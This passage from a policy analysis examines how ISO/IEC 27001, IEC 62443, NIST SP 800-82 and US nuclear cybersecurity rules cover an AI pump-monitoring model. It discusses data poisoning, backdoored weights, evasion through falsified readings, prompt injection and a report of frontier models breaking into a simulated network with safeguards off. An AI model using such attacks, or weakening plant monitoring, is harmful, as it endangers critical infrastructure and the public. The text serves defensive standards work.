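| Theft: an attacker rebuilds the model from its answers | Logging (8.15), monitoring (8.16) | Partly | Monitoring may reveal unusual use, but there is no advice on limiting queries |
| Drift: retraining makes the model worse | Change management (8.32), testing (8.29) | Partly | New weights need tests and a fallback plan, but no required accuracy |
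| Drift: conditions change and the model does not | None directly | Missing | Nothing in the computer system has changed |

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, independent testers should check that a system works as expected and only as expected. This control is sensible, but it is hard to apply to backdoors in AI models. Testers can read an ordinary program's code to look for functions that nobody asked for, but they cannot read a model's weights in this way, and their tests are unlikely to trigger a backdoor.

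Input checks have a similar weakness against evasion. In the earlier example, an attacker shifted the vibration and flow readings until the model predicted 70 °C instead of 65 °C, so a bearing at 78 °C no longer raised a flag. An input check might reject a negative flow or a vibration reading beyond the sensor's range, but it would accept the attacker's values because a healthy pump could produce each of them.

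The most useful advice for machine learning is in 27002's guidance on secure coding (8.28), though it was probably not written with machine learning in mind. It suggests checking that the output of a complex algorithm lies within safe bounds before a critical application uses it. The checking code is simple, so engineers can prove it correct much more easily than they could the algorithm. If the control version of the model sets the pump's speed, a few lines of ordinary code could reject any speed that would leave the plant short of cooling water, whether the bad command came from poisoning, evasion or drift. A bounds check does little for the alarm version, because its most dangerous output is "normal", which no bounds check can reject. A conventional alarm at a fixed bearing temperature, independent of the model, would be a better backstop.

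The advice on logging also needs some interpretation. It suggests recording log-ins, changes to settings, access to files and similar events. After a missed fault, investigators could see from these records who had used the system, but not which readings the model received or what it predicted. The company would also have to log the inputs, the prediction, the threshold and the version of the weights, which would take up very little storage.

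The guidance on test information (8.33) fits less well. When a company copies operational data for testing, it should authorise and log each copy, and delete the data as soon as testing is complete. Authorising and logging are just as useful for training data, but prompt deletion is a problem because engineers need to keep the same test readings to compare next month's model with this month's. A model's weights can also retain information about its training data, so a company that classifies its process data as confidential should probably classify the weights the same way.

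The clearest gap is model drift, because change management begins only when someone changes the computer system. If a mechanic fits a bearing that runs 8 °C cooler, the model's input data changes but its software, weights and settings stay the same, and the IT department may never hear about it. Security monitoring (8.16) includes comparing systems with a baseline of normal behaviour, but its examples are crashed programs, malware traffic and unauthorised access, which drift does not cause.

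Yet this kind of drift is easy to detect. On healthy readings, the measured temperature minus the predicted one should average roughly zero. After the new bearing is installed, it averages about −8 °C, which a daily check would show almost at once. The company could write its own control requiring an engineer to investigate when the average stays more than 3 °C from zero for a week. ISO/IEC 27001 allows this, but a company that works only from Annex A's list may not think of it.

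### Is a duty to assess risk enough?

Some of the gaps may matter less than the table suggests, because 27001 states that the controls in Annex A are not exhaustive. The model, its weights and its training data are all valuable to the company, so they are assets as 27002 defines them. If they are within the scope, the company must assess the risks to their confidentiality, integrity and availability, such as theft, which damages confidentiality, and poisoning, which damages integrity. The standard makes no exception for new technology. The company must then determine every control that is necessary, so the lack of a control for AI in Annex A does not excuse leaving a model unprotected.

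The guidance supports this reading, since it recommends analysing new technology for security risks and reviewing designs against known attack patterns. NIST has published a taxonomy that includes poisoning and evasion, so both count as known. An auditor would have good grounds to object if the pump model were within the scope but the risk assessment did not mention poisoning.

Another argument for general rules is practical. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a guide to using these standards together, says that a risk-based approach gives organisations flexibility when technology and threats change quickly. A detailed AI checklist written in 2022, when the current 27001 was published, would probably have included little about language-model assistants.

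A duty to consider a risk provides neither a test nor a threshold. An auditor can ask whether the company considered evasion, but has little to check the answer against if the company says it did and judged evasion unlikely. The standard calls for a realistic estimate of likelihood, but there are few documented poisoning cases and none involved industrial equipment, so nobody can use them to calculate how often attackers will poison pump models. The company's likelihood score of 2 out of 5 is therefore a guess, as is the competitor's score.

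ISO/IEC 27001 also doesn't set a password length or a deadline for security updates, but auditors of ordinary software can draw on public lists of known flaws, tools that scan for them and widely accepted update periods. A company that ignores a serious flaw for a year therefore looks negligent. Machine learning has fewer such reference points. A company could report how well its model handles ordinary attacks and leave out tailored ones, which defeated the fixed power-grid detectors described earlier, without breaking any rule in 27001.

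Drift is even harder to bring under the duty. The risk assessment concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and a drifting model loses none of these in the usual sense, since nobody has altered, stolen or blocked anything. However, the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 defined integrity as accuracy and completeness, and 27002 counts natural and accidental causes among the risks to information. On that reading, a prediction that is wrong by 8 °C has lost its integrity. This seems the better interpretation for a power station, but a security team could reasonably treat drift as a maintenance problem and leave it to the engineers, who may assume that the security team is dealing with it.

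Newer standards fill some of the gaps. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI. ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, gives advice on attacks such as poisoning and model theft, but it largely omits accidental failures, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*.

A company can also choose to make its duty under 27001 more demanding. Clause 6.2 requires it to set security objectives, measurable where practicable, and to monitor them. It could set an objective that the pump model flags 95% of simulated bearing faults, including faults hidden by falsified readings, with no more than one false alarm per pump each month. An auditor could then check the results against those figures. The company could also meet the clause with an easier objective, such as training all its engineers in AI security once a year.

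## How does IEC 62443 treat an AI component in a control system?

IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial automation and control systems, developed mainly by the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association. It is more specific than ISO/IEC 27001 because it sets technical requirements for control systems and the products in them, and grades those requirements by how capable an attacker they should resist. None of the requirement titles for products mentions machine learning. Several requirements still protect a model's files and connections, but they do much less to secure what the model has learned.

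### The parts of the series

IEC 62443-2-1 requires the operator, which the series calls the asset owner, to have a security programme that includes rules on user access, configuration changes, incidents and backups. Under part 3-2, the operator divides its system into zones and conduits. The IEC describes a zone as a grouping of assets based on risk, and conduits as the communications between zones. The operator assesses the risk to each zone and conduit and sets a target security level for it.

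Part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), sets the requirements for a complete control system. Part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops its products, from threat modelling to testing and security updates. Part 4-2 (IEC, 2019) sets technical requirements for individual products, or components.

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 group their requirements under seven headings, called foundational requirements. Identification and authentication control establishes who or what is connecting, and use control limits what they may do. System integrity guards against unauthorised changes, while data confidentiality prevents unauthorised disclosure. Restricted data flow separates networks. Timely response to events means recording and reporting violations, and resource availability means keeping essential functions running during an attack.

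### The four security levels

Each security level describes an attacker. The wording in the table comes from *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, intended to adapt part 4-2 to a new EU law. The draft went out for comment in February 2026 and may still change. The last column shows how Schneider Electric, a large supplier, explains the levels to customers in its *IEC 62443 Standard*.

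| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Supplier's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental misuse | n/a | n/a | n/a | Someone who makes a mistake |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low | Lone hacker |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate | Hacker group |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High | Nation state |

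The operator sets a target level for each zone, and a supplier states the capability level of its product. The achieved level is what the installed system actually reaches. A server with capability level 3 will achieve less if the plant never changes its default password. Each level can also differ between the seven foundational requirements, so a zone might need level 3 for system integrity and only level 1 for data confidentiality. (These levels have nothing to do with the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, which concern dangerous failures.)

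### A zone plan for the pump model

Suppose the company with the gas-fired power station applies part 3-2 to the alarm version of its pump model. It first decides which equipment to assess, and includes the computers that train the model, which are easy to forget because they are in an office and control nothing. It then roughly assesses the worst outcome, a missed fault that breaks the pump and cuts the station's output for weeks. Next, it groups the equipment into zones.

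| Zone | Contents | What it sends through conduits |
|---|---|---|
| Pump control | Sensors, controller, shutdown circuit | Live readings to the monitoring zone |
| Monitoring | Model, its server, operator's alarm screen | Readings to the plant data zone |
| Plant data | Historian | Past readings to the training zone |
| Training | Data team's computers, test data | New weights to the monitoring zone |

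In the plan, readings leave the control network and new weights have to come back in, so an intruder in the training zone could silence the alarm without access to the control room. If the company gives the training zone the low target security level of an ordinary office, it undermines the higher target of the monitoring zone.

The company now sets the target for the monitoring zone. Under Part 3-2, the operator chooses the scoring method, so the company can reuse its earlier scale and limit of 8. It scores the consequences at 5 because a long outage would affect many customers. It then estimates how likely each kind of attacker is to attack the zone, and to succeed, if the zone has no protection.

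| Attacker | Likelihood | Consequences | Risk | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless employee (level 1) | 3 | 5 | 15 | No |
| Lone intruder with generic skills (level 2) | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Group that knows control systems (level 3) | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Nation state (level 4) | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |

The lone intruder is the most capable attacker whose risk is unacceptable, so the target is level 2. The company's management approves the target, and its engineers look for components that can meet it or make up for any shortfall with other measures, such as a firewall.

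For the advisory version, the company might score the consequences at 3. The four risks would then be 9, 6, 3 and 3, and the target would be level 1. That target is weak because level 1 does not address deliberate attacks. *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) points out that many level 1 requirements are so generic that suppliers can meet them in outdated ways, and argues for level 2 as the minimum for components. A level 1 product, for example, has to check whether its stored files have changed but not who created them, so an intruder who replaces the weights can often avoid detection by recalculating the checksum.

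### Which type of component is a model?

The 2019 edition of part 4-2 divides components into software applications, embedded devices, host devices and network devices. Most requirements are the same for all four, as Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains in *IEC 62443-4-2, the need to secure components*. Each type also has some requirements of its own.

The pump model fits best as part of a software application, and the server it runs on is a host device. If a supplier built the same model into a smart vibration sensor, the model would be part of an embedded device and would come under different additional requirements. A weights file alone fits none of the component types, so a supplier that sold only new weights, for the plant to load into software it already owned, could reasonably argue that it was not selling a component.

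The European draft would make the question less important. It deletes the separate clauses for each component type and gives every requirement its own conditions for when it applies. Input validation, for instance, would apply to every external interface of any component.

### What the requirements do for the model

The draft also states what an evaluator should look for at each level, so readers can see how much protection a higher level would add. The table covers the five system integrity requirements that matter most for the pump model.

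| Requirement | What it reaches | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds | Level 4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and information integrity (CR 3.4) | Weights, threshold | Check for changes | Check of origin | Automatic alert | Nothing |
| Support for updates (CR 3.10) | New weights | Updates can be installed | Check of origin and integrity before installation; automatic download, notification or scheduling | Nothing | Nothing |
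| Communication integrity (CR 3.1) | Readings, alarms | Integrity checks on data sent | Check of integrity and origin on data received | Nothing | Nothing |
| Input validation (CR 3.5) | Readings | Resilience against invalid data | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deterministic output (CR 3.6) | Alarms, commands | Predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

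The weights get the best protection. CR 3.4 covers software, configuration "and other information", which is broad enough to include them, although the supplier lists the files that need checking and may leave some out if it gives a reason. CR 3.14, on the boot process, calls for a check on everything the component needs to start up and run, but the evaluator's criterion mentions only files relevant to starting up, so a product that loads its weights after startup could pass without checking them. A check of origin proves only who supplied the file. It would not detect a problem with weights signed by a supplier unaware that an intruder had poisoned the training data.

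The level 2 check on the origin of live readings would stop an intruder on the network from injecting false values or replaying old ones, if the sensors can sign what they send. Many older sensors cannot, in which case the draft allows the plant to use other measures or explicitly accept the risk. Input validation adds little protection against evasion, for the same reason that the input checks in ISO/IEC 27002 add little.

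The same requirement is relevant to language models. CENELEC gives "unintentionally interpreting data as instructions" as an example of what validation should prevent, which is also a fair description of prompt injection. The example probably refers to older attacks on databases, but a maintenance assistant that reads suppliers' manuals would struggle to meet the requirement if an evaluator took it literally.

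The "deterministic output" requirement covers what a component does when an attack stops it from working normally. It doesn't rule out unpredictable models. The supplier can have the output switch off, stay at its last good value or go to a fixed value. For the control version, holding the last pump speed may be sensible. For the alarm version, holding the last good value would be dangerous because that value is nearly always "no alarm". A fixed "monitoring unavailable" signal would be better. None of these options helps if the model has been fooled, since the software then appears to be working normally. The requirement also doesn't cover drift, which can happen without an attack.

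Part 4-2 contains little about training, which happens before the component reaches the plant. If a supplier trains the model, part 4-1 applies to its development process and requires it to model threats and test its defences against them. The supplier would have to test for poisoning and evasion if it listed them as threats, but it could overlook both and still have well-kept records for everything else. If the plant retrains the model itself, the operator's security programme under part 2-1 and the zone plan cover the work.

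ISA's official view of how IEC 62443 applies to AI is hard to determine. Its position paper *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* lists poisoning and prompt injection among "genuinely new forms of attack" and says AI has "no well-established assurance regime". Yet it recommends IEC 62443 as a "flexible and comprehensive framework" for current and future vulnerabilities. The series is flexible, but it does not fully cover evasion and drift.

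### Do sophisticated attacks still need scarce skills?

The levels are based on the assumption that an attacker's means, skills and resources rise together. An attacker who uses sophisticated means is expected to have specialist knowledge and at least moderate funds, and few people have both. The company above could therefore give the specialist group a likelihood of only 1.

AI weakens this assumption. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), frontier models with their safeguards switched off can break into a well-secured simulated network without human help, though it was a company network with no active defenders. Safeguards on the leading models may only delay the spread of such abilities, because in 2025 the models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and the Institute has since measured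 a smaller gap.

Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Cheap open models have made the attacks faster and less expensive. But the agency also said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. This looks more like a rise in level 2 attacks than amateurs becoming capable of level 4 attacks. The agency expects worse, and its *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

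To hide a failing bearing, an attacker still has to know which readings the monitoring model uses, what normal values look like at that plant and how to reach the right conduit. An AI model can help an intruder understand a stolen network diagram, but someone still has to steal the diagram. The attacker also needs a motive, which easier access to tools does not provide.

Even so, a one-point change in a guessed score can change the company's target. If AI tools raise the likelihood of a specialist-grade attack from 1 to 2, the risk in the third row goes from 5 to 10, and the target rises from level 2 to level 3. Operators know far more about the consequences of an attack than about its likelihood, so they would probably do better to start from the consequences and assume that a lone intruder may now have sophisticated tools.

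Moving to level 3 would bring some benefits, such as requiring a second proof of identity as well as a password, but for the five requirements in the earlier table it adds only an automatic alert when someone tries to change a file. Higher levels mostly make the model harder to reach. An attacker who does reach it faces the same input checks at level 4 as at level 1.

### A "bright line" for AI in critical infrastructure

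Another way to limit the damage is to restrict what AI may do. Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, and a group of equipment suppliers proposed this in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). ISA published it as a briefing but states that it is not the association's official position.

The proposal sorts control systems into three tiers by how bad a failure would be. The top tier includes safety-related systems at nuclear plants and the most important grid control systems. In that tier, generative AI may advise, but a human "command broker" must make every decision. Other machine learning may act on its own there and take over from the operator. The group reasons that machine learning can be "deterministic", meaning that the same inputs give the same output and engineers can test it, whereas a chatbot may answer differently each time.

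Under this rule, the control version of the pump model could run anywhere, while a language-model assistant could act on its own only in the lowest tier, and only to a limited extent. Regulators could check the rule easily, and keeping chatbots away from controls makes sense while prompt injection remains unsolved. The proposal also calls for simulated attacks (red-teaming) on both kinds of AI in the upper two tiers.

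A model that gives repeatable answers can still repeat the same error. After a mechanic fits a cooler-running bearing, for example, the pump model will be wrong by the same 8 °C every time. Repeatability also helps an attacker who has stolen a copy of the model, because the real one will respond identically. According to the briefing, machine-learning systems can also "learn" and adjust during use, in which case earlier test results no longer describe the current model.

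One of the group's own examples counts against the rule. An operator relies on a machine-learning forecast to decide how much power a vehicle-charging station may draw. The forecast is wrong, the station overloads its line, and the surrounding area loses power. This happens even though the model is of the supposedly safe kind and there is a human in the loop. The group suggests that software checks against live grid data could have prevented the failure.

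The line between the top and middle tiers is also oddly placed, because generative AI needs a human decision in both. The table of criteria allows machine learning to control safety-related nuclear systems, but the text elsewhere recommends that AI in those systems be "restricted", without exempting machine learning. CISA and its partners are more cautious about any AI acting without a human in the loop.

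The briefing's history of digital controls describes a more useful approach. When controllers became too complex to verify completely, engineers surrounded some of them with a simple logic device that they could test in full. This resembles the bounds check suggested earlier for the control version of the pump model, except that the check runs in a separate device. That device may itself have to meet IEC 61508 if it prevents dangerous failures.

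### How NIST SP 800-82 relates

NIST's counterpart to the series is SP 800-82, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, whose third revision was published in 2023 (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). It explains how to secure OT without harming performance, reliability or safety, and includes a version of NIST's main control catalogue adapted to OT. It has no equivalent of the four attacker-based levels, so an operator can use SP 800-82 to plan its security programme and an IEC 62443 level to tell suppliers what to deliver. The third revision also brought the guide closer to other OT standards, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NIST SP 800-82r3 document published focusing on expansion in scope*.

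A fourth revision may deal with AI more directly. In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST proposed new or expanded guidance on AI, machine learning and "behavioral anomaly detection" in OT, and asked the public which technologies to highlight. The pump model's task is very close to anomaly detection, so the revision could help its operators if it covers how to protect such a detector as well as use one.

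## When do nuclear cybersecurity rules apply to AI?

US cybersecurity rules apply to an AI-enabled component at a nuclear plant if an attack on it could harm a safety, security or emergency function. The main regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, does not mention AI, so the same test applies to a neural network as to any other digital device. A plant's owner cannot exclude the control room from scope, although ISO/IEC 27001 would let a company do so. Owners of some newer reactors may choose a different regulation, 10 CFR 73.110, under which coverage depends largely on how much radiation an attack could release, so the same pump model could need strict protection under 73.54 but none under 73.110.

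### From functions to critical digital assets

A plant applying 73.54 starts with the functions the regulation covers, which the eCFR lists as safety, security and emergency preparedness, including off-site communications. It then finds the computers and networks associated with those functions, along with any support systems that would harm those functions if compromised. Finally, it analyses these systems to identify the individual assets it must protect, which NRC guidance calls critical digital assets (CDAs).

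A safety system may contain hundreds or even thousands of digital devices, but the NRC expects a plant to protect as CDAs only those that could adversely affect a function if an attacker compromised them. Neither the regulation nor its guidance lists particular devices. Each plant has to decide which of its own devices qualify, so the same model of device may be a CDA at one plant and not at another.

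The regulation suits machine learning better than its age suggests. It covers attacks on the integrity or confidentiality of "data and/or software", so it applies to a model's weights whether they count as data or software. It therefore covers poisoning, evasion and weight theft. It does not cover drift, which happens without an attack.

A plant must provide "high assurance" of protection against attackers up to the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the adversaries a plant must withstand. The owner therefore cannot choose a weaker attacker, as it could under IEC 62443, or accept a risk because its own scoring rates an attack as unlikely. In a June 2026 proposal to revise its security rules, the NRC (2026) says the design basis threat focuses on non-state actors, so a plant may not have to plan for a foreign government's best hackers.

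### Five levels and a one-way street

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), describes one accepted way to meet the regulation. Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* notes that the guide describes a five-level security architecture. Level 0 is the outside world and level 4 holds the most important safety and security equipment, so the numbering is the reverse of the Purdue Model's.

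Data may flow outwards from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back. Plants can enforce this with a data diode, a device whose hardware can send data in only one direction. An intruder in the business network might then read the pump's temperatures but could not send a command to the pump. The NRC says that, as a result of 73.54, operating plants have isolated the computers that monitor and control safety systems from outside communications.

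The advisory version of the pump model fits this design easily because it can run outside the diode on a copy of the readings. The alarm version is harder to place. If it runs outside, its warning cannot get back through the diode to the operator, but if it runs inside, engineers need another way to bring in new weights. They would probably check the file and carry it in on a portable drive. A plant that retrains its model every month would therefore give an attacker a monthly chance to get past the diode.

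Under 73.54, a plant must also evaluate any modification to a protected asset before implementing it. Installing retrained weights almost certainly counts as a modification, because new weights change which faults the model detects. However, the regulation does not prescribe an evaluation method, so a plant could evaluate new weights without looking for a backdoor. A plant would find it very hard to comply if its model kept learning while running, because each change would take effect before anyone could evaluate it.

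Plants can also base their cybersecurity plans on NEI 08-09, a template that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published in 2010 and supplemented in 2018. The NRC accepts both documents as standard approaches. An engineer who wants to install a model should read the plant's approved plan as well as the regulation.

After the commissioners' 2010 decision on generating-side equipment, plants rewrote their cybersecurity plans to include the parts of the turbine hall and electrical yard that matter to radiological safety. For an AI model that monitors a transformer, the link to safety depends on what the transformer does. The link is clear if the transformer brings in outside power for the reactor's safety pumps. If it only sends electricity out to customers, the link is weaker, and the grid rules may apply instead.

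### The industry's attempt to narrow the rule

In June 2014, Anthony Pietrangelo of the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC to apply its cybersecurity rule to far fewer devices. Under the proposed wording, a plant would protect only the systems needed to prevent core damage or sabotage of spent fuel, and those whose failure would cause a scram (a sudden reactor shutdown). The institute complained that plants were applying security controls to hundreds or thousands of devices with no direct link to sabotage, including fax machines, pagers, hand-held calibration devices and some calculators. It argued that this work took time and money away from the devices that mattered. It also accused the NRC of adding the broad wording to the final 2009 rule without letting the public comment.

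The NRC (2021) denied the petition seven years later. It answered the procedural complaint by saying that its 2006 proposal had already covered computers whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness, and that the final text only spelled this out. On the main point, it argued that an attacker can cause sabotage indirectly, through a device that could not damage the reactor on its own, and that emergency systems belonged in the rule because they limit the harm after a successful attack. Plants could already leave out fax machines if their analysis showed that a compromise would not matter.

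The agency had also reviewed its cybersecurity programme in 2019 and concluded that better guidance could fix the problems with choosing CDAs. An update to Regulatory Guide 5.71, which accompanies the June 2026 proposal, would provide some of that guidance. It would cut about 19% of the guide's controls to focus on safety and security instead of general "cybersecurity hygiene".

The institute had a fair point about calculators, but the NRC's denial matters a good deal for AI because most monitoring models could only cause harm indirectly. Under the narrower wording, a plant could have argued that a model that only raises alarms is exempt because it is not needed to prevent core damage and cannot cause a scram. To exempt the same model under the existing wording, the plant has to show that a silenced alarm would not impair a safety function.

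### A test based on consequences

The NRC wrote 10 CFR 73.110 for plants licensed under Part 53, its new framework for advanced reactors. Owners of these plants may choose it in place of 73.54. The regulation, eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, calls for "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance", and for protection in proportion to what an attack could cause. Only two consequences bring a digital asset into scope:

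- The attack impairs functions that prevent a release of radioactive material, and people outside the site could receive more than the dose allowed in the licensing rules.
- The attack impairs digital security functions that the plant needs to meet its physical security requirements.

The NRC's draft guide sets out up to three rounds of analysis. In the first, the operator uses existing safety and security studies to check whether the plant's design would prevent both consequences whatever an attacker did to the computers. If it would, the operator can stop there. If not, the operator studies how an attacker could reach the functions that matter and tries to close those routes with simple measures, such as a ban on wireless devices or a data diode. If any routes remain, engineers carry out a third round, in which they trace the attack step by step, identify the critical systems and their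 digital assets, and choose specific controls for them.

If a small reactor can cool itself by natural circulation when every pump stops, an attacker who takes over the pumps cannot cause a large release, so the analysis may end in the first round. In that case, the AI model used for the pumps needs no protection under 73.110, even if it controls them without human involvement.

A plant can rely on analogue or passive protection only if it also considers the digital equipment that maintains it. The NRC gives the example of a digital calibration tool that a supplier delivers with malicious code inside. Technicians use the tool to adjust an analogue safety system, which then no longer works properly. An AI model could create the same risk if engineers use its predictions to decide when to inspect the valves that start natural circulation. An attacker might disable the cooling by making the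 model recommend fewer inspections.

### What is in force

All older operating plants remain under Section 73.54. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, and Section 73.110 became available with it. The accompanying guide, which the NRC issued in March 2026, covers only Part 53 plants.

The June 2026 proposal would also let new applicants under the two older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, choose 73.110. A company planning a conventional large reactor could then use the consequence-based test. Public comments closed on 27 July. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change the NRC had finalised under the same executive order, so the security proposal was still pending then.

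The proposal would also end separate reports of cyberattacks to the NRC. No plant has ever filed one, because plants have reported such events through the ordinary channels for safety and security problems. The change is reasonable, but it could make attacks on AI models harder to count. If a poisoned model misses a failing bearing, the plant may report only a broken pump, and nobody may look for an attacker.

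### The pump model under both tests

Suppose the pump supplies cooling water to safety equipment. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to each version of the model at a plant under 73.54 and at two kinds of plant under 73.110. These are judgements, and a real plant would need its own analysis.

| Version | 73.54 | 73.110, reactor that depends on the pump | 73.110, reactor that cools itself |
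|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Depends on how far engineers rely on it | Probably outside if other checks would catch the fault | Outside |
| Alarm | Probably a CDA | Covered unless another safeguard would prevent a large release | Outside |
| Control | CDA | Covered unless another safeguard would prevent a large release | Outside |

The control version clearly falls under 73.54, because an attacker who controls the model can stop the pump. The alarm version also qualifies fairly clearly, because NRC staff count a "reduction in reliability" as an adverse impact, and a pump that wears out unnoticed is less reliable.

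Whether the advisory version is a CDA is debatable. The staff's definition refers to a "direct" harmful effect, and a bad recommendation does nothing until an engineer follows it. But the agency rejected the 2014 petition partly because attackers can reach a reactor indirectly. The answer depends largely on what else protects the pump. The plant has a good case for leaving the model out if mechanics still inspect the pump every three months and a separate alarm sounds at a fixed temperature. That case is weak if the plant has cancelled the inspections because the model made them seem unnecessary, and plants often buy these models to avoid such inspections. A change to the maintenance schedule could therefore make the model a CDA, possibly without the cybersecurity team's knowledge.

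Under 73.110, whether the rules apply to an AI model depends more on the reactor than on the model. This is sensible if the aim is to protect the public from radiation. But the owner of a self-cooling reactor is still free to install a badly protected model that could shut the station for weeks, and the incentive to protect it would have to come from the owner's interest in selling electricity.

Both regulations cover physical security, so an AI model that watches a plant's cameras for intruders would generally need protection, even at a reactor that cools itself. Such models may become more common because the June proposal would replace fixed lighting requirements with a general duty to detect intruders, which plants could meet with newer technology.

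### Does existing guidance leave gaps for AI?

In June 2023, the NRC began a study of whether its rules were adequate for AI. The Southwest Research Institute carried out the study and published the results in October 2024. Its researchers started with the agency's regulatory guides, which are often more detailed than the regulations, and then looked for conflicts in the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating the AI.

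They examined more than 500 guides and found potential gaps in 71, which they sorted into eight kinds.

| Kind of gap | Problem |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person does work which AI could do |
| Special computations | Reviewers have too little guidance for judging calculations made with AI |
| Testing before operation | Lists of systems to test may omit AI, which may need extra tests |
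| Control-room conditions | Guides aim to keep operators safe in a room that an autonomous plant might leave empty |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people carry out routine checks |
| Software for safety-related uses | Guides are adequate for AI but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve for certified professionals some tasks that AI could assist with |
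| Training and human factors | Operators' training may no longer match their work |

The largest number of guides fell under periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the pump model also belongs. The researchers discuss cybersecurity under testing before operation, rather than as one of the eight kinds. They recommend thorough cybersecurity testing for AI systems whether or not they perform a safety function. This recommendation is broader than 73.54, which would not require tests of a model outside the CDA list. It is also vague, since testing for poisoning has little in common with testing passwords.

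The NRC views these results optimistically. NRC data scientist Matt Dennis said that the regulations "are fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence" (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). On a 2026 web page, the NRC calls the framework "generally sufficient" but says more guidance may help in some areas.

The researchers found few regulations that hindered the use of AI, mainly because most regulations require a result without specifying who or what must produce it. The exceptions included calculations for emergency core cooling, which must use models based on physics. Flexible rules let a plant use AI, but they can leave an inspector without criteria for deciding whether a particular pump model is secure enough.

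Later that year, Dennis (2025) similarly told colleagues in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. The working group was considering six recommendations from the institute. Four were for guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of AI calculations and predictions. The other two were to study what other federal agencies had done and to run a pilot programme on AI that the industry was likely to use.

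The group considered nine ways forward. It put writing new regulations among the least desirable, along with changing nothing, relying on outside AI standards and revising the old guides one by one. It preferred new guidance, ranging from an internal handbook for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI for all purposes. Dennis observed that a handbook might help inspectors but not a plant writing its cybersecurity plan. The group suggested starting with specific uses, such as online monitoring, which the pump model does.

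This plan seems reasonable. The broad duties in 10 CFR 73.54 already cover poisoned weights and falsified readings, so a new regulation might add little and cause delay. Plants lack an agreed way to show that they have met those duties for an AI model.

Participants in an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reached a compatible conclusion about a very similar use of AI, a fictional system that detects anomalies in live plant data. Over two workshops, regulators, plant operators and technologists worked through a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they saw real benefits but considered technical justification an ongoing challenge. They suggested independent checks on the data, records of where it came from, and tight limits to stop a model from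 operating in conditions it was not trained on. The checks and records would make data poisoning harder, and the limits would help with unfamiliar inputs, which the cybersecurity rules do not cover when no attacker is involved. Participants also recommended a new group to write technical guidance, so this exercise did not produce an agreed test either.

### AI, cloud services and plants that run themselves

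The levels and diodes of Regulatory Guide 5.71 work best when everything important is inside the plant. The NRC's cybersecurity staff expect that to change. In their 2026 slides, *Cybersecurity Enhancements*, they warn that remote access and autonomous operation could jeopardise an architecture built around a perimeter. They have studied a possible alternative called "zero trust", which focuses security measures on each user, device and resource instead of on the boundary around them.

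The staff also expect that plants may want to manage CDAs and their data through cloud services. A supplier could then monitor pumps at twenty plants with one model and learn from faults at all of them, but an attacker could also affect all twenty from one place. The staff are researching how to limit the added risk from weaknesses at outside companies, and say the work may inform future guidance. For now, a plant that wants to run the alarm version in the cloud has to show how it would keep its safety systems isolated while accepting alarms from a remote computer, which looks nearly impossible under the one-way design.

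The slides mostly cover AI as a security tool. The staff have published research on using machine learning to help analyse cyberattacks, and they are studying the benefits and risks of AI within a plant's cybersecurity systems. A model that detects worn bearings poses different problems from a tool that detects intruders, and the slides contain no plan for securing models of that kind. The NRC's broader work on AI, including a 2024 paper with its British and Canadian counterparts, deals with general principles.

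Staff have published a possible framework for describing how autonomously a system operates, and they are still researching the operational and cybersecurity risks of autonomy. The motive for autonomy is partly financial, since a small reactor cannot easily pay for as many operators as a large one. The advisory and alarm versions of the pump model would be much less useful in an autonomous plant, because nobody would be there to read them.

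The NRC is moving routine cybersecurity inspections of operating plants from every two years to every three, and giving inspectors more guidance on choosing which CDAs to inspect by risk and consequence. Inspectors who choose by consequence may reasonably spend their time on the reactor protection system and never review the pump's records.

### The IAEA's grades and IEC 62645

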